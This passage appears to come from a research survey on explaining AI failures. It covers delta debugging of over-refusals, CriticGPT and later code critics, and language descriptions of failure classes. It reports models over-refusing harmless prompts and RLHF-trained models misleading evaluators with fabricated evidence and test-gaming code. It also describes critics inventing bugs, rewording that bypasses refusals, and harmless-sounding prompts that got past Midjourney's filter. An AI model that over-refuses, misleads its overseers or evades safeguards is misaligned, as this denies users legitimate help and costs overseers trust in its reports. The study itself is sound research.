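Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse the shortened prompt for a different reason than the original, which would be slippage. Deleting one part of a prompt can change how the model treats the rest. A prompt may also contain several fragments that the model would refuse, and DDOR returns only one. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the fragment as a minimal sufficient trigger that need not be the only cause.

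A fragment is "sufficient" only in the sense that the model refuses it when it stands alone. The model may still answer a longer prompt that contains it. The researchers had GPT-4o write sensitive-sounding prompts with a harmless purpose around the fragments, and used two other models to filter out any that were actually harmful. Qwen3-30B refused 30% of the prompts containing one fragment, 38% of those containing two fragments on the same topic, and 31% of those containing three. Someone who saw the fragment "kill" and concluded that the model refuses any request containing that word would probably be wrong most of the time.

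Replacing the fragment in the original prompt is better evidence, because it tests the prompt that the user actually wrote. If the refusal ends when only the fragment changes, the fragment was a cause by Cleve and Zeller's definition. Zhou and colleagues did this for six models released in 2025, with GPT-4o choosing the replacement words. They compared the results with letting GPT-4o rewrite the whole prompt. The table gives the share of refused prompts that each model then answered:

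| Model | OR-Bench: fragment changed | OR-Bench: whole prompt rewritten | XSTest: fragment changed | XSTest: whole prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 56% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 59% | 87% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 50% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62% | 72% | 92% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57% | 73% | 83% | 96% |
| Average | 52% | 64% | 86% | 83% |

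On XSTest, changing the fragment usually ended the refusal, though the samples appear to be small. DeepSeek's 92.31%, for instance, would fit 12 prompts out of 13. On OR-Bench, nearly half of the refusals remained. The researchers attribute this to other triggers in the longer prompts, which DDOR leaves in place and a complete rewrite removes. They did not try changing a different fragment of the same length, so some of the successes may come from rewording in general rather than from changing the particular words DDOR picked.

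Some of the OR-Bench refusals may also have been correct. Three experts labelled 300 OR-Bench prompts, including 150 from the supposedly harmless set that DDOR tried to repair. The error rates in the paper imply that the experts considered 56 of those 150 harmful. One prompt in the set asks how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. Getting a model to answer such a question by substituting a gentler synonym is not a repair. Zhou and colleagues expect models to keep refusing harmful requests after rewording because the meaning stays the same, but the repair rate alone doesn't show whether a rewording corrected a mistaken refusal or bypassed the model's safeguards.

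A user who has a refused prompt and access to the same model can repeat the experiment in a minute by changing the word and asking again. The user does not have to trust DDOR or its judge, and finds out how to get an answer. The model's developer would still not know why the model reacts to "kill" in a question about Python.

### Questions that shrink to "did"

The fragment in the "kill" example looks like an explanation, but an earlier experiment with a similar method produced fragments that clearly did not. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried to find which words a model relied on when it answered a question. Their method, *input reduction*, estimates how much the model's confidence in its answer depends on each word, deletes the least important word, and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. The remaining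 words should be the ones the model relied on.

One model was given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, who took money from John Jacob Astor for a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

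This example was typical. Reduced questions averaged between two and three words, both for reading questions like this one and for questions about pictures. People scored 81 out of 100 on the original reading questions and 32 on the reduced ones, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. They preferred a reduced reading question to one that had lost the same number of words at random only 54% of the time.

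In another example, input reduction went wrong at the first step. The paragraph said where each of two football teams had practised, and the question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Input reduction first deleted "Broncos". Without that word, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer with about 90% confidence. The method then kept deleting words from a question that no longer made sense.

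Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The models had been trained to answer sensible questions confidently, but never to be unsure about nonsense. The researchers therefore gave the models further training to be uncertain about reduced questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, but the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". The average reduced reading question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on such questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened questions did not have this effect.

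The result is a reason to be careful about using reduction as explanation, since a reducer checks that the output stays the same but not why. The word "did" shows that the model answers a meaningless question with great confidence, and anyone who has the model can confirm this. But it does not explain how the model answered the original question. "Kill" might also fail to explain a refusal, and the failure would be harder to catch because a reader who sees an alarming word next to a refusal has no reason to look further.

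Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that their fragments are less arbitrary. They grouped 994 fragments from GPT-5 into 15 clusters, such as malware and fake documents, and report that all were related to safety. However, GPT-5 itself analysed and named the clusters, and the researchers did not ask people to predict from a fragment which other prompts the model would refuse.

Later work also used input reduction. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to look for what caused a sentiment classifier's errors, and repeated the warning that the model's confidence must be meaningful on unfamiliar inputs. The effect of removing words also depends on the model. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) tested a model that could label a question about a picture "unanswerable". The model gave 72% of the questions that label when about half of the words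 were removed.

One can also work in the opposite direction, changing as little of the prompt as possible until the unwanted behaviour stops. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, do this for outputs that a classifier marks as toxic, negative or politically slanted. They mostly replace words with underscores so the model can tell something is missing, as in "How do I ____ a python process running in the background?" Most of the original prompt survives, so there is less risk of explaining a different prompt. They also point out that a model may give different outputs for the same prompt. One therefore has to measure how much a change to the prompt alters the probability of the behaviour, not just whether the behaviour stops.

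### When the same prompt fails only some of the time

Suppose a model refuses a harmless prompt in 20% of runs, and a reducer deletes a word that has nothing to do with the refusal. The model will still refuse the shorter prompt in 20% of runs, so a single run has an 80% chance of passing, in which case the reducer will restore the word by mistake. If the reducer runs the shorter prompt ten times, the chance that every run passes is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At that rate, it will wrongly keep about one of every ten removable words. Reducing the chance of a mistake to below 1% takes 21 runs for each word tested.

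A reducer that accepts a candidate after any failure can also make the opposite mistake. It may settle on a prompt that fails far less often than the original, which is then harder for a person to reproduce. Requiring several failures guards against this but makes the reducer more likely to reject good candidates. The table shows the trade-off for an original that fails in 20% of runs:

| Runs per candidate | Failures required | Chance of rejecting a candidate that also fails 20% of the time | Chance of accepting one that fails only 5% of the time |
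|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 38% | 9% |
| 30 | 4 | 12% | 6% |
| 100 | 11 | 0.6% | 1% |

For a fixed number of runs, a stricter threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Making both unlikely takes more runs. At 100 runs per candidate, an OR-Bench prompt for which DDOR needs about 18 queries would need nearly 1,800.

DDOR queries the model once per candidate, with the *temperature* set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. This removes most of the randomness, but not all. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full help. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the prompts received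 more than one verdict, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Part of the variation at temperature 0 probably comes from small rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the model, and part comes from the judge. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge labelled the replies inconsistently. A reducer can't distinguish this inconsistency in the judge from a change in the model's behaviour.

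For one of the models, Larsen found that a single run at temperature 0 matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time. Querying the model once per prompt, as DDOR does, is therefore reasonable for most prompts. It is riskier for borderline prompts, where the unstable verdicts were concentrated, and a reducer keeps testing such prompts. A fragment that triggers a refusal at temperature 0 also may not reliably trigger one in a chat product that runs at a higher temperature.

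A reducer can save time by doing extra runs only when a verdict is doubtful. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) worked with simulations of a small robot and of a building's elevators, where a full day of traffic took around five minutes to simulate. Their basic method runs every candidate 30 times and uses statistical tests to compare its failures with the original's. A faster version runs each candidate once and provisionally accepts it if it fails in a similar way to the original. Otherwise, the reducer runs the candidate 30 times. If it still doesn't fail reliably, the reducer returns to an earlier version that does. The final result also has to pass the 30-run test.

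This makes sense because seeing a failure that occurs in 20% of runs is much more informative than not seeing it. The faster version had a lower median time in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals in every scenario. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long simulation has more points where random variation can change the outcome, so cutting the irrelevant parts removes some of the randomness. A reducer is also more likely to accept a candidate that fails often, which would raise the failure rate of the shortened tests. This makes failures easier for a person to confirm, since a short case that fails nearly every time needs only a run or two to check. The researchers tested only simulated machines, so the result may not hold for prompts, where removing context could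 just as well make a model's reply less predictable.

Another way to save money is to search with a cheap oracle and check the result with an expensive one. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions that coding agents use to decide which set of stored instructions to load. During delta debugging, a language model imitates that decision in about two seconds. The model can wrongly treat a deletion as safe, so SkillReducer then tests the shortened description in the real agent. If the agent no longer loads the right instructions, SkillReducer puts back the deleted clause that helps most, and returns to the original description if three such repairs are not enough. DDOR's users could similarly check their results by running the final fragment, and the original prompt with the fragment replaced, a few dozen times each.

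### Shortening prompts that work

Delta debugging can preserve a correct output as easily as a failure, and two papers from September 2026 look for the shortest prompt that still works. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) aims to shorten prompts because long ones are slower and more expensive and can make a model less accurate. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, also wanted to know which parts of a prompt a model needs. They studied a *few-shot* prompt, which teaches the model a task by example. The prompt showed how to turn two related requests for Python code into numbered requirements and a logical formula.

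Their reducer kept a deletion only if the model produced the same formulas as before on two test problems, and did so again in a repeat run. If the second run differed, the reducer treated the result as unresolved and restored the text. The researchers say that this may leave removable text in the prompt but prevents the reducer from deleting too much. The rule suits behaviour that is almost certain to occur. If a prompt triggers a refusal in only 20% of runs, a rule that requires two refusals in a row would reject a shortened version 96% of the time, even if that version triggered the refusal just as often.

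Across six models and two temperatures, the reducer removed an average of 65% of the example's 1,749 characters. It removed 73% of the notes on how one request related to the next and 43% of the labels that identified each request. The researchers conclude that the models rely on the pattern of labels and formulas, and that most of the explanatory prose is unnecessary.

However, two matching runs did not guarantee a reliable prompt. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times, only four of the six models reproduced the original results every time at temperature 0, and only three did at temperature 0.5. They used only one example prompt and two test problems, so different parts of the prompt might matter for another task.

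The shortened prompts also depended on the model. At temperature 0, the prompt shortened using one version of Google's Gemma had about 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) and worked on the other five models, with an average accuracy of 97%. The prompt from Qwen-2.5-32B had about 63 tokens and worked on none of the other five. At temperature 0.5, the Qwen prompt had about 97 tokens and worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 93%.

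## Written critiques of code: CriticGPT

A reducer returns a smaller input, but the reader still has to work out what is wrong. A critique is a written explanation of the problem. The best-known system for writing critiques is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. The method depends on people noticing mistakes, and ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming harder to notice. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls this a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

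### Planting bugs to train a critic

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF too, which raises an obvious problem. A rater who can't find the bug in a program also can't tell whether a critique has found it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got around this by paying contractors to plant the bugs. They illustrate it with a Python function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

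```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line to `return [[]] * n`. This looks equivalent, but it puts the same list in all *n* positions, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. Data collection and training then went as follows:

1. The contractor described the planted bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, and made it trickier if not. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
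3. They compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description.
4. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented bug, and how good it was overall.
5. A *reward model* learned to predict the overall ratings, and further training pushed the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.

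Raters know what the planted bug is, so they can check whether a critique mentions it. They agreed with each other more often about this than about anything else on the form, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But if a critique names the planted bug and adds an obscure false claim, the rater has to judge that claim without help and may reward it.

### The reviewer, the model and the two together

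McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments.

On planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more than the contractors did, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. This was CriticGPT's home ground, since most of its training data had planted bugs. The researchers therefore also used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier contractor had caught. The preferences there were weaker:

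| Comparison | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. At 95%, each figure has a margin of roughly four to six percentage points, so the table gives no evidence that raters preferred either the joint critiques or CriticGPT's own.

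People working alone missed serious problems most often, while CriticGPT and the human-machine teams missed about equally few. People alone also made the fewest invented or trivial complaints, followed by the teams, then CriticGPT, then ChatGPT. A person working with CriticGPT therefore contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. The edit records fit this, since contractors often kept or removed CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

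All of these results are ratings, and a rater can prefer a critique that is wrong. Another experiment used ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and critique together, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

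CriticGPT deserves credit for some of that gap, because it had picked out the answers to re-examine. Some of the gap may also have arisen because contractors found fault after being swayed by a fluent critique. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, since nobody independently established which answers were flawed.

A test on competition programming problems avoided this difficulty and is the paper's most direct measurement of whether people reached the right answer. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic, an early version, could not spot the bugs either, so the result is limited evidence about what a better critic could do.

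### How many complaints to make

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

They controlled the balance with a search procedure called *Force Sampling Beam Search*. CriticGPT writes a critique as a series of quoted passages from the code, each followed by a comment. The procedure starts a quotation for it, so that it has to choose something to criticise, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, starts a new quotation in each, and samples four more continuations of both. After four rounds there are 28 critiques of various lengths, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of:

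```
reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages
```

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 3.0 and one with five scores 2.2. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 3.2 and 2.7, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.5, the totals are 4.0 and 4.7, and the longer one ranks higher. The researchers tried four bonus values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five passages, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results.

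Changing the bonus doesn't require retraining the critic, but someone still has to choose its value. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would lead to the best-trained ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings for each one. Setting the bonus too high can mislead trainers, who OpenAI acknowledged sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

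### Critics since 2024

CriticGPT read one short block of code at a time and could not run it. Its successor at OpenAI can search a whole project and execute code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that both abilities helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use. The team let the new reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms down, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 outside *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) a day. Pull request authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure is only a rough guide to how many comments were right, since an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a valid warning.

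Critics have kept improving at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In February 2026, the best AI reviewer named the bug among its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July the figure was 71.9%. Detection rates were up to 25.5 points lower on private code from a large company, where recognising a bug more often depended on knowledge of the rest of the project. The benchmark does not count false alarms, so a reviewer's score does not fall if its other four comments are invented.

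Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found the same trade-off as McAleese and colleagues, in which catching more defective programs also meant flagging more correct ones. The programs were short Python functions that passed the tests shown to the auditing model, and those that failed a hidden set of tests counted as defective. The auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading. In at least one of eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling 20 readings by three families of models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%.

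At these rates, most alarms would be false wherever defects are uncommon. If 100 of every 1,000 programs were defective, eight readings would flag 30 of those and 144 of the 900 correct ones, so only about one flagged program in six would have a defect. Dong's defects were unusually hard to find, since every one had already passed some tests. Many were also debatable. Two models reviewed 57 defective programs that every auditor had missed, and judged that the specification didn't settle the right output for 44 of them.

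Models asked to repair code also try to fix bugs that don't exist. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), a model with four billion parameters left a correct program alone only 30.6% of the time. Training it to pass unit tests lowered that rate to 19.3%. Training that also rewarded precise edits raised it to 48.0%, even though the training data contained no correct programs.

One response is to have another model check the critic's comments. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes such a filter for code reviews at the software company Atlassian, with a precision and recall of 0.85 in its evaluation. It therefore missed 15% of the invented comments, and 15% of the comments it flagged were not invented. A developer still has to decide whether to believe the comments that pass the filter.

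### A comment that a reader can run

How hard that decision is depends on how the critic writes the comment. Here are two possible comments on the altered `n_lists` function:

> **A.** `[[]] * n` puts the same list in every position, so changing the list in one position changes it in all of them.
>
> **B.** This function handles memory unsafely and may cause unexpected behaviour in larger programs.

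Comment A names an expression and says what it does. Someone who knows Python well can confirm it by reading. Anyone else can confirm it if the critic also supplies something to run:

```
rows = n_lists(3)
rows[0].append("x")
print(rows)    # prints [['x'], ['x'], ['x']]
```

Two of the three lists should have stayed empty. Comment B might be a vague description of the same bug, or the critic might have made it up. No single run could prove the comment false, because its wording ("may" and "larger programs") always leaves another case to try.

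Dong's auditing system labels a finding "verified" if code produced it and can reproduce it, and "raised" if it is only a model's reading. Dong also tried to check the auditor's complaints about 20 programs that had passed every hidden test. The check extracted inputs from the complaints and compared each program's output on them with that of a reference solution. The outputs differed for two programs, so the auditor may have found faults that the tests missed. Nine programs matched the reference on every extracted input. The complaints about the other nine yielded no valid input, so this check could neither confirm nor refute them.

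CriticGPT's critiques had to quote the code but did not have to give an input that triggers the bug. In one of OpenAI's examples, a function is supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, and it checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get around this with a similarly named folder or with a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. A reader can test the first claim by requesting `/safedir2/secret.txt`, which the check lets through.

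The objection is correct, but CriticGPT's suggested fix is incomplete. The fix compares whole folder names with `os.path.commonpath`, using paths the function had already computed. This blocks `/safedir2`, but a link inside `/safedir` can still lead outside it, because those paths don't show where links go. A reader who trusted the critique because the objection was correct would have left a vulnerability in the program. The same critique also included a complaint that opening files as read-only could create "unintended vulnerabilities", though the task didn't require writing to files.

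Another sample critique concerns an encryption program. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments is invented, but don't say which. One comment is that the program throws away the tag that would reveal tampering with a message, which is a real weakness. The other is a warning that the program imports its encryption library, `pycryptodome`, under the name `Crypto` instead of the library's preferred name, `Cryptodome`. This seems to be the invented one, since `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate version of the library. Both comments are equally confident and mention security, so a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell them apart by their wording, but could do so by trying the import.

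### Do explanations inform people or persuade them?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI system's answer. In the paper's main example, a person has to decide whether to believe an AI system's answer that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

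Most explanations in the reviewed research do not help a reader check whether the system's answer is right. A system that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. Those words may all be favourable while the rest of the review is damning, so a reader who looks only at them will accept a wrong answer. Several studies found that people trusted a system more when it gave an explanation, and one found this effect regardless of the explanation's quality.

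Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies, asking whether a person and a system together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld classed only the one with interactive explanations as allowing verification. That choice is reasonable, but it shows how much the pattern depends on such judgements.

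Refuting a bug report doesn't prove that a program is correct, just as finding that a route crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. When a critic finds no bugs, the reader has nothing to check. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because a team may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The same OpenAI team gives a formula for when a comment is worth showing to a developer, and it makes the value of easy checking concrete:

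```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, a false alarm wastes ten minutes, and every comment also takes time to check. If checking a comment takes half an hour of reading, the comment is worth showing only if it has at least a 57% chance of being right. If the comment comes with an input that takes two minutes to run, a 17% chance is enough. A critic that supplies runnable inputs can therefore be wrong much more often and still produce comments worth showing.

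Training on human approval can make checking harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. On questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers from before RLHF and 65.1% of those from after. The model hardly became more accurate, but it learned to defend wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence.

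On programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs they chose, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually tried two or three simple inputs, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others, and that were harder to read. Evaluators could run these programs but didn't know which inputs would make them fail, and a critic that supplied a failing input would give them that information. The models in this study were small, and only ten students judged the programs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

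CriticGPT also learned from human ratings, so it had some incentive to write critiques that merely sounded right. The planted bugs reduced that incentive without removing it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a stricter way to select critiques for training. A model revises its answer using the critique, and the critique is kept only if the revised answer is correct. But a model may fix its answer even after reading a vague or irrelevant critique, so the method adds a second check on whether the critique was relevant and useful. That check again depends on judgement.

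Replacing human judges with models would not remove the problem of persuasion. *Tampered ML* (2026) applies the planted-bug technique to proposals for machine learning experiments, using pairs of proposals that differ by one deliberate flaw. Leading models often failed to pick the sounder proposal. They favoured specific, openly described procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw.

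### Directing attention to the right place

A defender of critiques can reply that a critique doesn't need to prove anything if it makes a reviewer look at a faulty line they would have skipped, because the reviewer can then work out what is wrong.

There is good evidence that models notice things people miss. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which describes an early forerunner of CriticGPT, people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Human reviewers had missed half of the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected, and these came to light only after developers merged the change. The best AI reviewer identified 64.2% of these missed bugs in its top five comments. But the benchmark measured only whether the right comment was among the five, and a developer would still have had to recognise it among as many as four others.

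Models can also detect faults that fixed checks miss. Dong tested an automatic check that traces each number in a scientific report back to its source. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data, but none of the 25 in which the fabricated numbers were consistent throughout. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and its stated reason was sound in 21 cases. A rule that allowed only runnable evidence would have discarded those warnings.

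The reply did less well when researchers tested it on reviewers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Some started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a "perfect" review that listed every planted fault and that the developers believed was machine-written.

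Developers given GPT-4's reviews kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those who started without one commented on a much wider range of places. Developers with GPT-4's reviews found more low-severity faults than developers working alone, but no more serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident in their own reviews. GPT-4's reviews drew attention to some lines at the expense of others, much as the prominent self-loops drew the Alloy students away from longer rings. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would presumably point to serious faults more often.

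*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial that may show a similar narrowing. Four people who rated a research paper based on the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four raters, this could easily be chance, and a shared critique written by a person might have had the same effect.

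A better model would not necessarily save reviewers time. Even developers who started from the "perfect" review took as long as those who started from nothing, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues did not test whether attaching failing inputs to the comments would have shortened that work. AI reviewers could supply such inputs more often than they do, since many can now run the code they review, but the best one in Yang and colleagues' benchmark did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

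## One-sentence descriptions of a class of failures

A critique covers one output, so a system that fails thousands of times would need thousands of critiques. Several research groups have instead built tools that look for what many failures have in common and describe it in a sentence, such as "the model ignores quantifiers". Such a sentence saves people from reading every case. It also covers new inputs, so readers can test it by trying some.

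### Two prompts, one picture

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, describe MultiMon, which finds failures of image generators without having to generate any images. A generator first converts the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and at the time most generators used a model called CLIP for this. If CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same embedding, the generator will draw much the same picture for both, and at least one picture will be wrong. MultiMon exploits this in three steps:

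1. It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as photo captions. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, leaving out any that a second embedding model also rates as similar in meaning.
2. It shows these pairs to GPT-4 and asks what general kinds of mistake they reveal, in enough detail that someone could produce more.
3. It gives each description back to GPT-4, asks for 82 new pairs that fit it, and checks how similar their CLIP embeddings are.

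GPT-4 produced 14 descriptions, on topics such as negation, quantifiers, numbers and positions. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs passed the researchers' threshold for similarity, and for seven at least three-quarters did. Similar embeddings do not guarantee a wrong picture, so two of the researchers also labelled images that four generators made from 200 pairs, without knowing where each pair came from. They found a wrong picture for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of pairs from a version of the system that started with random captions.

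GPT-4 seems to have relied mostly on the 150 pairs, not on what it already knew about CLIP's weaknesses. Without the pairs, the language models the researchers tried named only two of the 14 failures, and new pairs based on those descriptions succeeded just 29.3% of the time. People could use the descriptions too. Working from two of them, the researchers took less than ten minutes to write many harmless-sounding prompts that passed the safety filter of the image generator Midjourney and produced gory pictures.

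Those generators are now long out of date, but the experiment also has a gap that matters for newer tools. MultiMon measures how often pairs that fit a description fail, but not how often comparable pairs that don't fit it fail. "A few cups" and "many cups" differ by only a word or two, and CLIP may give similar embeddings to any two sentences that differ so little. The sentences in the comparison pairs were less alike, such as "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". The 80% therefore shows that the pictures were wrong, but not that quantifiers or negation caused the errors.

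### Comparing failure rates inside and outside the description

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, worked on the broader problem of describing how two collections of text differ. Their system, D5, can describe failures if one collection contains inputs that a model got wrong and the other contains inputs it got right. The general procedure is:

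1. Run the model on many inputs, record which ones fail, and split the inputs at random into two halves.
2. Show a language model examples from the first half and ask it to propose descriptions of what the failures have in common.
3. Have a separate judge mark which inputs in the second, held-out half match each description, without seeing which ones failed.
4. Compare the failure rate of the matching inputs with that of the rest.
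5. Correct for the number of descriptions tried.

Suppose an image generator gets 100 of 200 held-out prompts wrong, and the proposed description is "ignores quantifiers such as 'few' and 'many'". The judge finds such a quantifier in 50 of the prompts.

| Held-out prompts | Wrong picture | Right picture | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that match the description | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 150 that do not | 60 | 90 | 40% |

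The generator produces a wrong picture for 80% of prompts with a quantifier and 40% of other prompts. Without the second figure, we could not link the failures to quantifiers, because the generator might fail on 80% of all prompts.

The description also covers 40 of the 100 failures, so its *coverage*, the share of failures it accounts for, is 40%. Even a perfect fix for prompts with quantifiers would leave 60 failures. A fix that only made those prompts as easy as the others would leave 20 of the 50 failing, so it would remove only 20 failures.

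A description can cover many failures or have a high failure rate and still be useless. "Fails on prompts that describe a scene" might cover every failure but have a failure rate no higher than average, while a description of one prompt could have a failure rate of 100% and cover almost nothing. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for school maths skills on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and the stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. As models improve, their remaining failures may become too scattered for a few sentences to cover.

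Testing the description on held-out prompts shows whether it predicts failures, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable or trying to mislead. A reader can also check it without the judge by writing ten prompts with quantifiers and ten without, then comparing the pictures. At the rates in the table, the prompts with quantifiers would produce more wrong pictures in over 90% of such comparisons.

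### Descriptions that fit by luck

A language model can easily propose 50 descriptions, and some will seem to work by chance. Suppose the gap had been smaller, with 30 of the 50 matching prompts failing (60%) and 70 of the other 150 (47%). A worthless description that matched 50 prompts at random would do at least this well about one time in fourteen. Of 50 worthless descriptions, three or four would look this good, and a report that printed only those would be convincing. A gap as large as 80% against 40% would arise by chance about once in a million tries, so it would easily remain significant after correcting for the 50 descriptions tested.

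A common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter standard the more descriptions there are and aims to limit the share of false ones among those it keeps. The D5 researchers picked 21 promising descriptions and had people check them on held-out text. With the limit set at 10%, the procedure kept 13 of them.

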